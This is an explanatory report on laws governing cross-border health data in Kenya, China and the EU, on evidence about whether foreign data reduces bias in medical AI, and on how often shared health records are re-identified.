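Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 classes health data as sensitive. Sending it abroad requires confirmation of appropriate safeguards and the patient's consent, which LEX Africa (2026) says must be explicit. Regulations from 2021 require health care providers to process the data in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) describes Kenya's protection of health data as more exhaustive than that of the United States.

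The consent rule is a serious obstacle to sharing old X-rays because the hospital would have to find thousands of former patients, many of whom have moved or changed their phone numbers. Truly anonymous images would fall outside the Act, but they would probably lack the labels the company needs.

In June 2026 a Kenyan court showed what can happen to a company that handles scans without meeting these laws. Rology Medical Kenya, the local affiliate of a company founded in Egypt, ran a platform where hospitals uploaded scans for radiologists elsewhere to interpret. It told the court that it had served more than 60,000 patients and worked with 40 public health facilities in a country short of radiologists. Four officials of the Kenya Association of Radiologists sued, arguing that the company exported images and medical histories without patients' informed consent and did not disclose who wrote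 the reports. Rology replied that it transmitted images securely, that licensed Kenyan radiologists reviewed every report before release, and that AI did not make the diagnoses.

Justice Patricia Nyaudi suspended Rology's operations until the company registers and complies with the data protection and digital health laws. "Registration is not a procedural nicety," the court said, according to Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears*. The order, quoted in Gitonga (2026), *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*, also told the health ministry and the medical council to cancel the company's approvals for handling patients' records. The judge faulted the council for giving no real answer to the charge that Rology was unregistered, and held that courts can act against a digital health system before any patient proves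 an injury.

The judgment did not ban the export of X-rays, and Rology can reopen if it complies. The constitutional violations that Mwanaspoti quotes concern health, consumer protection and fair labour practices, although the court also found that the council had exposed patients to a risk of privacy breaches. The radiologists who brought the case also had a professional interest, since they complained that Rology had an unfair advantage over locally licensed doctors. The suspension leaves patients worse off at any of those 40 facilities that cannot find another radiologist.

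A company that only wants to test its software is in a better position than Rology because it does not diagnose anyone. If it ran the software at a Nairobi hospital and exported the counts, it would avoid the consent rule for transfers. It would still need to check whether it has to register, and a Kenyan research partner would help.

Parts of Kenya's legal framework are before the courts. The High Court struck down the Digital Health Act of 2023, but the Court of Appeal suspended that decision, so the Act remains in force until the appeal ends. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the High Court declared a 2% fee in the 2025 data exchange regulations unconstitutional because the public had too little say in it. The judge gave the government 120 days to correct the problem. Rology has to comply with these regulations, but the ruling concerns the fee rather than the rules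 on patients' data. Kenya's health agreement with the United States is also in dispute, though the Court of Appeal let it go ahead in October, according to allAfrica.

### China

A Chinese hospital would have the most official steps to complete. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats medical information as sensitive. A hospital that relies on consent must ask the patient separately for permission to send the information abroad, and explain who will receive it and why. The law does not cover anonymous information, but records count as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process, which rules out coded records.

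Under rules from March 2024, the next step depends on how many people's sensitive data the hospital has exported since 1 January of the current year. If the total is below 10,000 people, the hospital can either sign the government's standard contract with the recipient and file it with the provincial authorities, or obtain a certificate from an approved body. If the total is 10,000 or more, it must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An exporter may not split up a dataset to avoid the assessment. Data the authorities have classed as "important" to national security or the economy needs an assessment whatever its size.

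Under 2018 measures, China's health authorities also require large health datasets to be stored on secure servers in the country and to pass a security review before any data goes abroad. As in Europe, letting a foreign researcher view records on a server in China counts as export.

China's separate rules on human genetic resources matter little for an X-ray test. The 2023 implementing rules define genetic resource information as data on genes and genomes derived from human material, and expressly exclude clinical data and images. The rules would apply to testing a model that combined X-rays with genome sequences. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese genetic material themselves, so the company would need a Chinese partner. Before sharing the genetic data, the partner would have to notify the health authorities and give them a backup copy. Exporting the genome sequences of more than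 500 people also requires a security review.

Testing at the Chinese hospital avoids nearly all of this, provided the software runs there. If the hospital uploads each X-ray to the company's server in France and gets a score back, the images have still crossed the border. The company would therefore have to install its model in China, which it may be reluctant to do for fear that someone will copy it.

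### A duty to test for bias, but no right to the data

European law also requires the kind of testing that its privacy rules make difficult. Under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk AI, such as X-ray software that needs outside certification as a medical device, must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. They must also use data that suits the people and places the product is for. But comparing ethnic groups, or patients with and without HIV, requires data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects.

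Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let makers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the AI part of its omnibus, the Commission proposed to extend this permission to all AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and to require only that the use be necessary, rather than strictly necessary. National Law Review reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in January 2026 that sensitive data should still be used only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

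Lawmakers accepted the wider scope but restored the strict test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, deleted Article 10(5) and put a new Article 4a in its place. A hospital that uses the French software can now rely on the permission as well as the company that makes it. Both must meet all of these conditions:

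- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias
- they use strong privacy protection, such as pseudonymisation, and limit reuse of the data
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality and with records of who looked
- the data is "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties"
- they delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends
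- they record why the test needed sensitive data

Strict necessity should not be hard to show for a simple comparison between ethnic groups. The condition on other parties is a bigger obstacle because it seems to stop the company from giving its labelled X-rays to an independent auditor. On a strict reading, the auditor could not even inspect them at the company's office. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat a test on the next version of the software. Both conditions protect patients, but they favour testing by the company that sells the product, which has the most to lose from a bad result.

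Article 4a also gives nobody a right to obtain data. A German hospital can still refuse to send its X-rays, and an EU permission does not override Kenya's consent rule or China's security assessment. German hospitals also rarely record ethnicity, so the company might have permission to use ethnicity data that the records don't contain.

Regulators have partly conceded the complaint that the law requires tests but withholds the data needed for them. The European Union now describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data. But it treats that use as exceptional, and it adds no duty to test AI outside the high-risk class. It has not given independent researchers a general right to test products on patients' records, although the European Health Data Space should let some of them apply for access.

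The permission already applies, but the duty to test will come later. The omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026) gives the same new date. (Most other high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, have until 2 December 2027.) A device type lawfully on the market by 2 August 2028 does not have to meet the new rules unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

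Even that duty may change before it applies. The omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection, and allows it to limit the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, including those on data and bias. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal to revise device law, which would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. If the proposal passes, the revised device rules will mostly determine how thoroughly a company must compare subgroups.

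## Whether data from more countries reveals and reduces bias

Laws that keep health records in their home country make medical AI less fair only if sharing those records would have revealed or reduced bias. Advocates of sharing usually assume that testing a model on patients from more countries reveals hidden faults, and that training it on those patients corrects them. Good evidence shows that foreign tests reveal faults, though some models do well abroad. The evidence that training on foreign data corrects faults is weaker. In several studies, a modest amount of data from the hospital that would use the model helped more than a large foreign dataset.

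### What happens when a model goes abroad

Rana and colleagues write that models trained on American and European chest X-rays lose up to 25 points of accuracy in African populations, even after further training on local data, but the study they cite does not support this. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) concerns models that screen for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs from four British hospital groups and one hospital in Vietnam. It includes no X-rays and no African patients. Some X-ray model may well lose 25 points in Africa, but the claim needs a different source.

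Nearly the same team did find a loss of about that size in Vietnam. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained COVID-19 models on patients in Oxford and tested them at four British hospital groups and two Vietnamese hospitals. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random infected patient above a random uninfected one (50% for guessing). Using only measurements that the Vietnamese hospitals also record, the models had an AUC of 76–82% in Britain. The best-performing type, a neural network, had an AUC of 58% in Ho Chi Minh City and 52% in Hanoi.

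Comparing sensitivity alone would not have shown this, because the neural network caught 91% of infected patients in Ho Chi Minh City, more than at any British site. But it also wrongly flagged 86% of the uninfected patients there.

The British and Vietnamese patients differed in more than nationality. The British patients had come to general hospitals, and 4–12% of them had COVID-19. The two Vietnamese hospitals treat only infectious diseases, and 65–75% of their patients had COVID-19. The model was trained to distinguish COVID-19 from the usual mix of emergencies, but in Vietnam it had to distinguish it from other serious infections, which is harder. It might have had the same problem in a British hospital for infectious diseases. The test was still useful because it showed that the model should not be used in the two Vietnamese hospitals without changes.

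Models can also lose accuracy when moved between two rich countries. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, 2026) compared intensive care patients in Dresden with those in MIMIC, the Boston database. They trained six types of model on each hospital's data and tested them on the other's. The table shows how many points of AUC the models lost.

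| What the model predicts | Boston models in Dresden | Dresden models in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 6–10 | 6–12 |
| A long stay | 15–20 | 1–9 |
| Return to intensive care | 4–9 | 1–10 |

Simple models usually lost the least performance when moved to another hospital. Models that predicted long stays transferred poorly from Boston to Dresden but much better from Dresden to Boston, probably because the length of a stay depends on how a hospital runs its wards as well as on how ill the patient is.

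Imaging results are mixed too. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, all ten models, trained on a British national collection, did nearly as well at another British hospital trust but poorly on foreign datasets. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of pregnancy ultrasound, of which only 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points at those centres. Eleven studies compared subgroups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 points by weight, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

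The best recent example of models staying accurate in a new country comes from Iraq. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 339 slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil. The models had been trained to grade prostate cancer on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides. They detected 97–99% of the slides that an experienced Iraqi pathologist judged cancerous, and wrongly flagged 6–15% of the benign ones. They agreed with the pathologists on the cancer's grade as closely as the pathologists agreed with each other (a score of 0.80 in both cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

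The Iraqi test was easier than daily use would be, because the team cut fresh slides from stored tissue to replace faded ones and scanned them all in Sweden. But three different scanners, including a cheap compact one, gave closely matching results. Tissue under a microscope probably varies less between countries than the way hospitals admit and measure patients. Muhammad Ali and colleagues reasonably conclude that models are not inevitably biased against populations missing from their training data, though they had to test on Iraqi tissue to reach that conclusion.

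By some accounts, tuberculosis software also performs fairly well in new countries. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* cites sensitivities of 86–91% in sub-Saharan Africa, but it gives no thresholds or false positive rates with them, so the figures are hard to interpret.

There is much less evidence on language models that also read images. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical models did worst on the darkest skin type, where MedGemma 1.5 scored 28% and LLaVA-Med 10%. These figures compare skin types within one set of images, so they can't be used to predict how either model would do in another country.

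### Unfamiliar skin or unfamiliar disease

A developer can't tell from a failed test which data to add. In dermatology, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pools 18 studies and finds that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. The usual explanation is that training sets contain few dark-skinned patients, but accuracy also fell in community clinics and on smartphone photographs. Patients at clinics in poorer countries mostly have eczema, fungal infections or scabies, while the big image collections consist largely of suspected cancers.

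Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of disease from that of skin tone in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. One of their models, trained on Western images of skin growths, averaged 62% accuracy across eight kinds of growth but only 21% across seven broad categories of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where guessing would give 14%. They then kept the diagnoses similar and varied the skin tone. The best and worst of three skin-tone groups differed by 10 to 18 points, depending on the model, and the model trained on growths did worst on the lightest group.

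Even that smaller difference may be mostly due to chance, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. All the images came from the United States, so the study only simulates a clinic in a poorer country.

Researchers at Google and Stanford had reached a similar conclusion in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025). They used cases from 22 clinics in California to test a model that chooses among 419 skin conditions. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three suggestions for 74% of the cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Errors were associated with certain groups of conditions, but not with age, sex or skin type. When the team resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, the figures rose to 84% and 79%. However, only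 63 of the roughly 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type had one of the two darkest types, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap in accuracy between skin types.

If the main problem is diseases unfamiliar to the model, a clinic in Kampala would gain little from more photographs of skin cancer on dark-skinned Americans and more from photographs of eczema and scabies. Researchers would still need a record of skin tone to check whether the improved model worked equally well across skin tones.

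### Whether new data closes the gap

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays missed disease more often in under-served groups. Developers can correct a model until its error rates match across groups, but Yang, Ghassemi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model made fair at one hospital is often no longer fair at another. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness result from elsewhere.

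Few studies have directly tested whether adding data from a new population reduces bias, which would mean measuring a fairness gap, adding the data to the training set, and measuring the gap again on the same patients. Yang, Clifton and colleagues come close, but they compared ways of training on pooled data that always included the Vietnamese records.

The training set had 42,385 hospital visits, of which 1,092 (2.6%) were Vietnamese. A neural network trained on the full set had an AUC of 85–90% at the British hospitals and 72% at the Vietnamese one. With the same data, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 86–91% in Britain and 84% in Vietnam, so choosing a different method removed most of the gap.

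They also trained a neural network with a correction that rewards it for treating the hospitals alike. Its AUC in Vietnam rose to 78%, and error rates became more similar across the five sites. The published rates fit a Vietnamese test group of 276 infected and 88 uninfected people. With the correction, the model correctly cleared 21 of the uninfected, up from 15, but caught 260 of the infected, down from 268. A doctor might reasonably prefer the model without the correction, since eight more missed infections could matter more than six fewer false alarms.

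Yang, Dung and colleagues compared foreign and local data more directly by testing the Oxford neural network unchanged, a network trained only on the Vietnamese hospital's patients, and the Oxford network after further training on those patients.

| Hospital | Oxford model, unchanged | Local data only | Oxford model plus local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | 58% | 66% | 71% |
| Hanoi | 52% | 66% | 65% |

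Local data produced most of the improvement. Starting from the British model may have added 4 points in Ho Chi Minh City and nothing in Hanoi, but both differences are within the margin of error.

The Dresden study is the most informative about the effect of data quantity. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict patient deaths using 250 to 16,000 local records, with and without 55,832 records from Boston. The Boston data helped when there were few local records. But models trained on Dresden data alone did consistently better above about 500 local records for logistic regression, the simplest model, 1,250 for a more flexible model and 4,250 for XGBoost. At those thresholds, the Boston records still outnumbered the local ones by at least 13 to 1, which probably pulled the models towards patterns specific to Boston.

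A busy intensive care unit could collect 500 records in about a year, but a rare-disease clinic might never see that many patients, and a hospital might never see that many from one small minority. Foreign data is most valuable in those cases. The Dresden figures are also averages over all patients, so they don't show whether the Boston records would have helped a small subgroup for longer.

Pooling records from several hospitals doesn't guarantee that a model will work well at each one either. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* evaluates models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models built on data from many hospitals did much worse at one site than models trained there, probably because the decision to move a child to intensive care depends on local beds and staff. Local training doesn't always bring a large gain, though. *Classifying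 abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* describes a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays that scored 0.668 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. An earlier model trained on foreign X-rays had scored 0.653 on Vietnamese patients. The two teams used different test images, so such a small difference is weak evidence that local training helped.

A few well-chosen examples can sometimes improve a model substantially. In the study by Kunwor and colleagues, a model already trained on a wide range of skin diseases reached 41% accuracy on the unfamiliar conditions when given ten labelled images of each category. The cancer model, given the same images, stayed at 19%. Rikhye and colleagues raised their model's accuracy to 86% on clinicians' photographs and 84% on patients' by adding examples of rarer conditions and retraining only its last layer. An accuracy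 of 41% is far too low for a clinic, but both results suggest that developers should find out what a model lacks before they request large numbers of records.

### Why more data can leave a bias in place

Adding more records doesn't correct an error that all the records share. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

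Suppose a health system spends $6,000 a year on white patients with a certain illness and $4,000 on equally ill Black patients. A model trained to use spending as a measure of illness will rank the Black patients as healthier. Adding records from ten more hospitals with the same spending pattern would reinforce the error. A fairness test that used spending as the true answer would pass the model, since it predicts spending correctly for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of bias by comparing an algorithm's scores with how ill patients actually were, using data from one health system. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted, which required no imported records.

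Measurements, like labels, can be biased. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, give the example of pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that overestimate blood oxygen levels in people with darker skin. A model trained on those readings inherits the error, whichever country the patients live in.

Hospitals also record the same thing in different ways. In Dresden, staff seem to enter ordinary room air as 21% oxygen for patients who are not on a ventilator, which makes a low figure a sign of health. Models trained on the Boston records instead linked less oxygen in the air supply to a higher risk of death. Levels of albumin, a blood protein, looked similar in both hospitals, but high albumin went with a lower risk of death in Boston and a higher one in Dresden. Checking that the two datasets looked alike before pooling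 them would have missed this difference.

Staff shortages can have a similar effect. Yang, Clifton and colleagues suspect that nurses at the busy Vietnamese hospital counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell. Breathing rate was the most useful input to their XGBoost model. Training the neural network without this input made error rates more equal across hospitals but reduced the network's AUC in Vietnam from 72% to 69%.

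The remedy is different again when a disease is more common in some places than in others. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports that only 8.3% of the software's tuberculosis flags were correct, because few of the patients had the disease. Adding X-rays from countries with a lot of tuberculosis would not by itself change that. A clinic with few tuberculosis patients would have to choose its own threshold for flagging the disease, or accept many false alarms.

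Other datasets can't be used to test fairness because they lack patients' demographic details. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of software for diagnosing fungal skin infections, finds that nearly half the studies leave out these details. Both algorithms that researchers retested on new populations performed worse, and without demographic details it is hard to tell which groups of patients were affected.

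### Ethnic categories that don't match

An auditor may not be able to combine results from two countries even when both record ethnicity. Alderman and colleagues point out that countries define race and ethnicity differently, and that tribe or caste may matter more in some places. Labelling every patient in an Indian dataset "Asian" would give the auditor no groups to compare, while caste labels would have no equivalent in a dataset from Boston. The auditor can merge categories until they match, but a broad category can hide the people for whom the software works badly.

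For example, to find the cause of a rare disease, software searches a patient's genome for unusual variants and lists the suspicious ones for a specialist. It judges what is unusual from reference databases, which often group people by continent, so a variant that is common in East Africa can look rare if the "African" group contains few East Africans. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* measured the effect in England's 100,000 Genomes Project (over 29,000 patients, according to Genomics England's *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses*). Specialists were three times less likely to accept a listed variant as the cause of disease in patients of East African ancestry than in those of European ancestry. The groups did not differ significantly in how often patients got a diagnosis, so the clearest harm was wasted work and false leads.

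One of the best arguments for new data comes from a genomics program in Uruguay. *Implementation of a medical genomics program for rare diseases in Uruguay* reports that when doctors compared patients' variants with those of other Uruguayans, between 16% and 21% of the variants that public databases listed as rare (below 0.1%) had a frequency above 1% in the local group. The doctors therefore ranked these variants lower as possible causes of disease. The Uruguayan frequencies are summary figures, so laboratories abroad could use them without receiving anyone's genome.

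Merging categories can harm training as well as testing. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained models to distinguish harmless from cancerous skin growths, using separate data for light, medium and dark skin. Combining the light and medium groups sometimes made the models worse.

### What STANDING Together asks datasets to record

An international group called STANDING Together has tried to make such problems visible before anyone trains or tests a model. Its recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, consist of 18 items for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. The creators should describe:

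- where the data came from, what patients were told about its use, and how the creators chose whom to include
- which groups the dataset contains, which are missing and why, and how many entries say "unknown" or "other"
- who recorded attributes such as ethnicity (preferably the patients themselves), and whether anyone merged categories later
- who assigned the labels, and whether they rest on a stand-in such as cost
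- known differences between groups in missing data or in the accuracy of measurements
- the permissions obtained, the privacy protections and, where relevant, respect for a community's data sovereignty

Dataset users should name the groups at risk before they test a model, then report its performance in each group with the uncertainty. They should also look for unexpected gaps. If individual labels could identify or endanger patients, the dataset's creators should publish totals instead.

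The group reached agreement through a Delphi process, in which experts vote in rounds and see how others responded. It began with a review of existing standards and a survey. Then 194 people from 25 countries voted online, of whom 106 returned for the next round and 71 for an extra round on a single late item. Removing an item took a 75% vote against it, and none were removed. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England, under a stricter rule that each item needed 70% support. They removed three items and added one. The often-quoted figure of 58 countries includes people who only looked at the drafts on the project's website.

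The recommendations call for an honest description of a dataset but set no minimum standard for what the dataset must contain. A dataset with no African patients can fully comply if its creators disclose this. The disclosure is still useful to a hospital in Uganda, which can then decide not to trust a product tested only on that dataset. Dataset creators can also share a description abroad when they can't share the patient records.

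Uptake has been slow. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian medical device regulators have acknowledged the recommendations, but that datasets still lack templates and practical guidance for following them. (Laws helped to write the recommendations.) They also explain that the items themselves do not prescribe a list of attributes such as ethnicity because the categories depend too much on local culture. This makes the recommendations usable everywhere, but two countries can both document their ethnic groups carefully and still use categories that cannot be compared.

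### A study that would settle the question

To measure how much foreign data adds, researchers would have to vary foreign and local data separately. Bohlen and colleagues' design is a good starting point, but it would need to add hospitals in poorer countries, results for subgroups, and a comparison with what the same money could buy locally.

For tuberculosis, the study could run at hospitals in several countries. Each would set aside a test group with sputum results and with sex, age and HIV status recorded in the same way. The researchers would then train the same model on four sets of X-rays:

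- 500 local patients
- the same 500 plus 50,000 foreign patients
- the same 500 plus as many extra local patients as the hospital could recruit for the cost of obtaining the foreign data
- all of these together

They would repeat this with smaller and larger local groups. For each model, they would use separate local patients to set a threshold that gives a false positive rate of, say, 10% in every subgroup, then measure sensitivity in the test group. A gap between men and women can shrink just because the model has got worse for men, so they should report each subgroup's sensitivity along with the gap.

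The test group has to be large. Suppose the foreign data lets the model catch 10% of the women's cases that it would otherwise miss, and makes it miss 5% that it would otherwise catch. Among men, 5% change in each direction. The gap then narrows by 5 points. Since both models score the same patients, only the patients whose result changes add to the uncertainty. Counting a newly caught case as +1 and a newly missed one as −1, the variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475 for women and 0.10 for men. For 80% power:

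n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1475 + 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 776

That means about 776 women and 776 men with tuberculosis. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospitals would have to screen nearly 39,000 people of each sex to find them, so it would be better to recruit patients whose diagnosis they already know.

If the extra local patients helped more than the 50,000 foreign ones, funders who want fairer AI should pay for sputum tests and record-keeping in countries that lack data. If the foreign data helped more, especially in small subgroups, the case for sharing would be much stronger. The answer may well differ between a common disease and a rare one, so one study of tuberculosis would not be enough.

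## How often shared health data is re-identified or misused

Sharing health records across borders for fairness tests exposes patients to some risk. The size of that risk is hard to know because anyone who identifies a patient from a record has little reason to disclose it. Researchers can, however, try to identify patients themselves and measure how often they succeed. Published success rates range from about 1 in 7,500 to nearly half, depending on how detailed the records were and whom the researchers tried to identify.

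### How a few facts single out a record

People can often be identified in a dataset that contains no names. A few ordinary facts, such as a patient's age, postcode and month of admission, may fit only one record. If another source lists the same facts with a name, combining the two identifies the patient.

In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a file of hospital stays from Washington State for $50. It contained no names but included ages, postcodes, diagnoses and months of admission. Sweeney compared it with newspaper reports about 81 people who had gone to hospital. For 35 of them (43%), exactly one record fitted the report. Someone who had read about a patient's car crash, for example, could also have learned from the hospital record about the patient's drinking or a sexually transmitted infection.

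In March 2026, *The Guardian* picked out one person's hospital records in de-identified data from UK Biobank, a charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers had accidentally put some of the charity's de-identified records online. One exposed dataset listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. A volunteer agreed to help and gave a reporter some personal health information, and the reporter found the matching records using the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

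The reporter needed only a few details because very few participants share the same combination of them. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so the births of 400,000 participants are spread over roughly 400 months, or about 1,000 people per month. If 2% of those 1,000 have had a particular operation, 20 remain. If the operation took place in the past 20 years and the reporter also knows the month, the expected number of other people who match is less than 0.1.

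UK Biobank replied, correctly, that identifying someone this way takes specific, matching information from another source. But relatives, colleagues and former partners often have such information, and many people post about their operations online. UK Biobank has itself warned that volunteers who publish their family history could be identified by anyone who compares it with the data, as Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports.

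### Why rare patients are most exposed

Sweeney and a colleague, Pierangela Samarati, had earlier proposed a measure of this exposure called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of the details an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode, belongs to at least k records. With a k of 5, someone who knows those details about a patient can narrow the search to five records at best, and has at most a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one. A hospital reaches its chosen k by making details vaguer, for instance by giving ages in ten-year bands, or by deleting the records that still stand out. (India's draft privacy score for datasets is based on the same number.)

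Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 patient records that list ethnic group, sex and one of six age bands. Sex and age band make 12 combinations within each ethnic group.

| Ethnic group | Patients | Average per combination of sex and age band |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 900 | 75 |
| Middle | 90 | 7.5 |
| Smallest | 10 | 0.8 |

The largest group reaches a k of 5 with little or no change. In the smallest group, most patients share their combination of characteristics with no one else. Even if the hospital deletes age, the group splits into about five men and five women, and adding HIV status would split it further. To reach a k of 5, the hospital would probably have to merge these ten people into "other" or leave them out. Either way, the fairness test would lose the patients it most needs to include.

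A record that is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the population. If a dataset's 1,000 patients are a small sample of a city, an outsider can't be sure that the only 34-year-old man in it is their 34-year-old neighbor. People with rare diseases have less of this protection. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a region of two million will have about 20 patients, and the regional specialist's records may include all of them.

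k-anonymity also has gaps. If all five men who match a description have HIV, an outsider learns that the neighbour has HIV without knowing which record is his. The hospital also has to guess which details outsiders know, and the dates of ten clinic visits would single out almost anyone.

In its report on a later breach, UK Biobank (2026) describes detailed rules for making volunteers harder to identify. Researchers can have a volunteer's location as a one-kilometre square or as a small census area, but not both, because the overlap might contain very few people. In thinly populated places, the square is ten kilometres wide. UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations and unedited notes, and blurs the faces in brain scans. It cannot do anything similar to a genome, which is unique to its owner, though an outsider would need another copy with a name attached to identify that person.

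### Searches that found almost no cases

Seastedt and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for cases of people being re-identified from health data, leaving out genetic data and security cameras. In the 65 papers they reviewed and other relevant articles, they found few reports of anyone publicly identifying a person from open health data. They also searched more than 10,000 American publications over the five years to September 2021 for words such as "re-identification" and "deanonymize". Of the 186 stories they found, 143 discussed the danger in the abstract, 20 covered research and 23 described an actual case, none involving health data. They argue that journalists were interested enough in the subject to have covered more cases if more had been publicly known.

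A 2011 systematic review by El Emam and colleagues covered 14 deliberate re-identification attacks on datasets of all kinds. On average, the attacks identified about a quarter of the records, or a third in health datasets, but most of the datasets had weak protection. Only two met existing standards for de-identification, and only one of those held health data. Researchers who attacked that dataset correctly identified 2 of about 15,000 patients, or 0.013%.

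This is good evidence that removing details helps, but weaker evidence that de-identified data is safe in general, because the low figure comes from a single experiment more than 15 years old. The figure is also an average over everyone in the file, whereas Sweeney's 43% was for people whose hospital stay had been in the news. Patients are at much greater risk if someone, such as a curious neighbour, is looking for them. Seastedt's team cites a more recent analysis of over a million patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which also estimated the risk to be low, given the resources an attacker would probably have.

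Searches of research papers and newspapers can find only the cases that somebody made public. If an insurer matched records to its customers and raised their premiums, it would have reason to hide this, and the customers would see only a higher price. The news search also covered only one country and found only stories that used one of a few technical words.

UK Biobank's own report says the charity knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their help, and expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. That rate is reliable only if UK Biobank heard about every case. If each case had a 1% chance of coming to its attention, there would be about a 5% chance that it heard of none even after 300 cases (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

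### Matching one chest to another

Much of the debate about sharing concerns chest X-rays, which can identify a patient even when the file contains no text. In 2022 Packhäuser and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two X-rays show the same person, using a public American collection of about 112,000 X-rays from 31,000 patients. The network learned to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same person give similar lists and images of different people do not. It judged about 96% of the test pairs correctly, including pairs taken years apart where the patient had developed a new disease in between.

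If the 4% error rate applied equally to X-rays of different people, comparing one image with 100,000 others would produce about 4,000 false matches. But an attacker can instead rank the images by similarity. When the collection held another X-ray of the same patient, the top-ranked image was nearly always of that patient.

Seastedt and colleagues point out that matching two X-rays to the same patient does not reveal who the patient is. The attacker still needs an X-ray with a name on it, or a carelessly cleaned dataset. Hospital staff and insurers have named X-rays, and so do criminals who break into hospital computers. Any of them could search a public collection for other X-rays of the same patient and read the attached labels. In a collection built for fairness tests, those labels would include ethnicity and perhaps HIV status. As an example of careless cleaning, Google cancelled the release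 of a chest X-ray dataset after finding that some images still contained patients' details.

### Clinical notes and language models

Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify than tables because a name can appear anywhere in the text. De-identification software tries to find and remove names, dates, addresses and telephone numbers. A tool that catches 99% of these still leaves about 10,000 in a collection of 100,000 notes with ten identifiers each. The software can also miss details that identify a patient indirectly, such as a remark that the patient coaches the town's only rowing team.

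In 2025 Morris and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the patients described in such notes. They used three tools to mask personal details in notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The best tool masked all the details the team had listed, but the model still identified the patient for 9% of the notes. A real attacker would normally find this harder, since the researchers had the hospital's own data to match against. In 2026 Jiang and colleagues also re-identified individual patients from notes that met the American safe harbor standard. They found that a model could make useful guesses about a patient's neighbourhood from the diagnosis alone.

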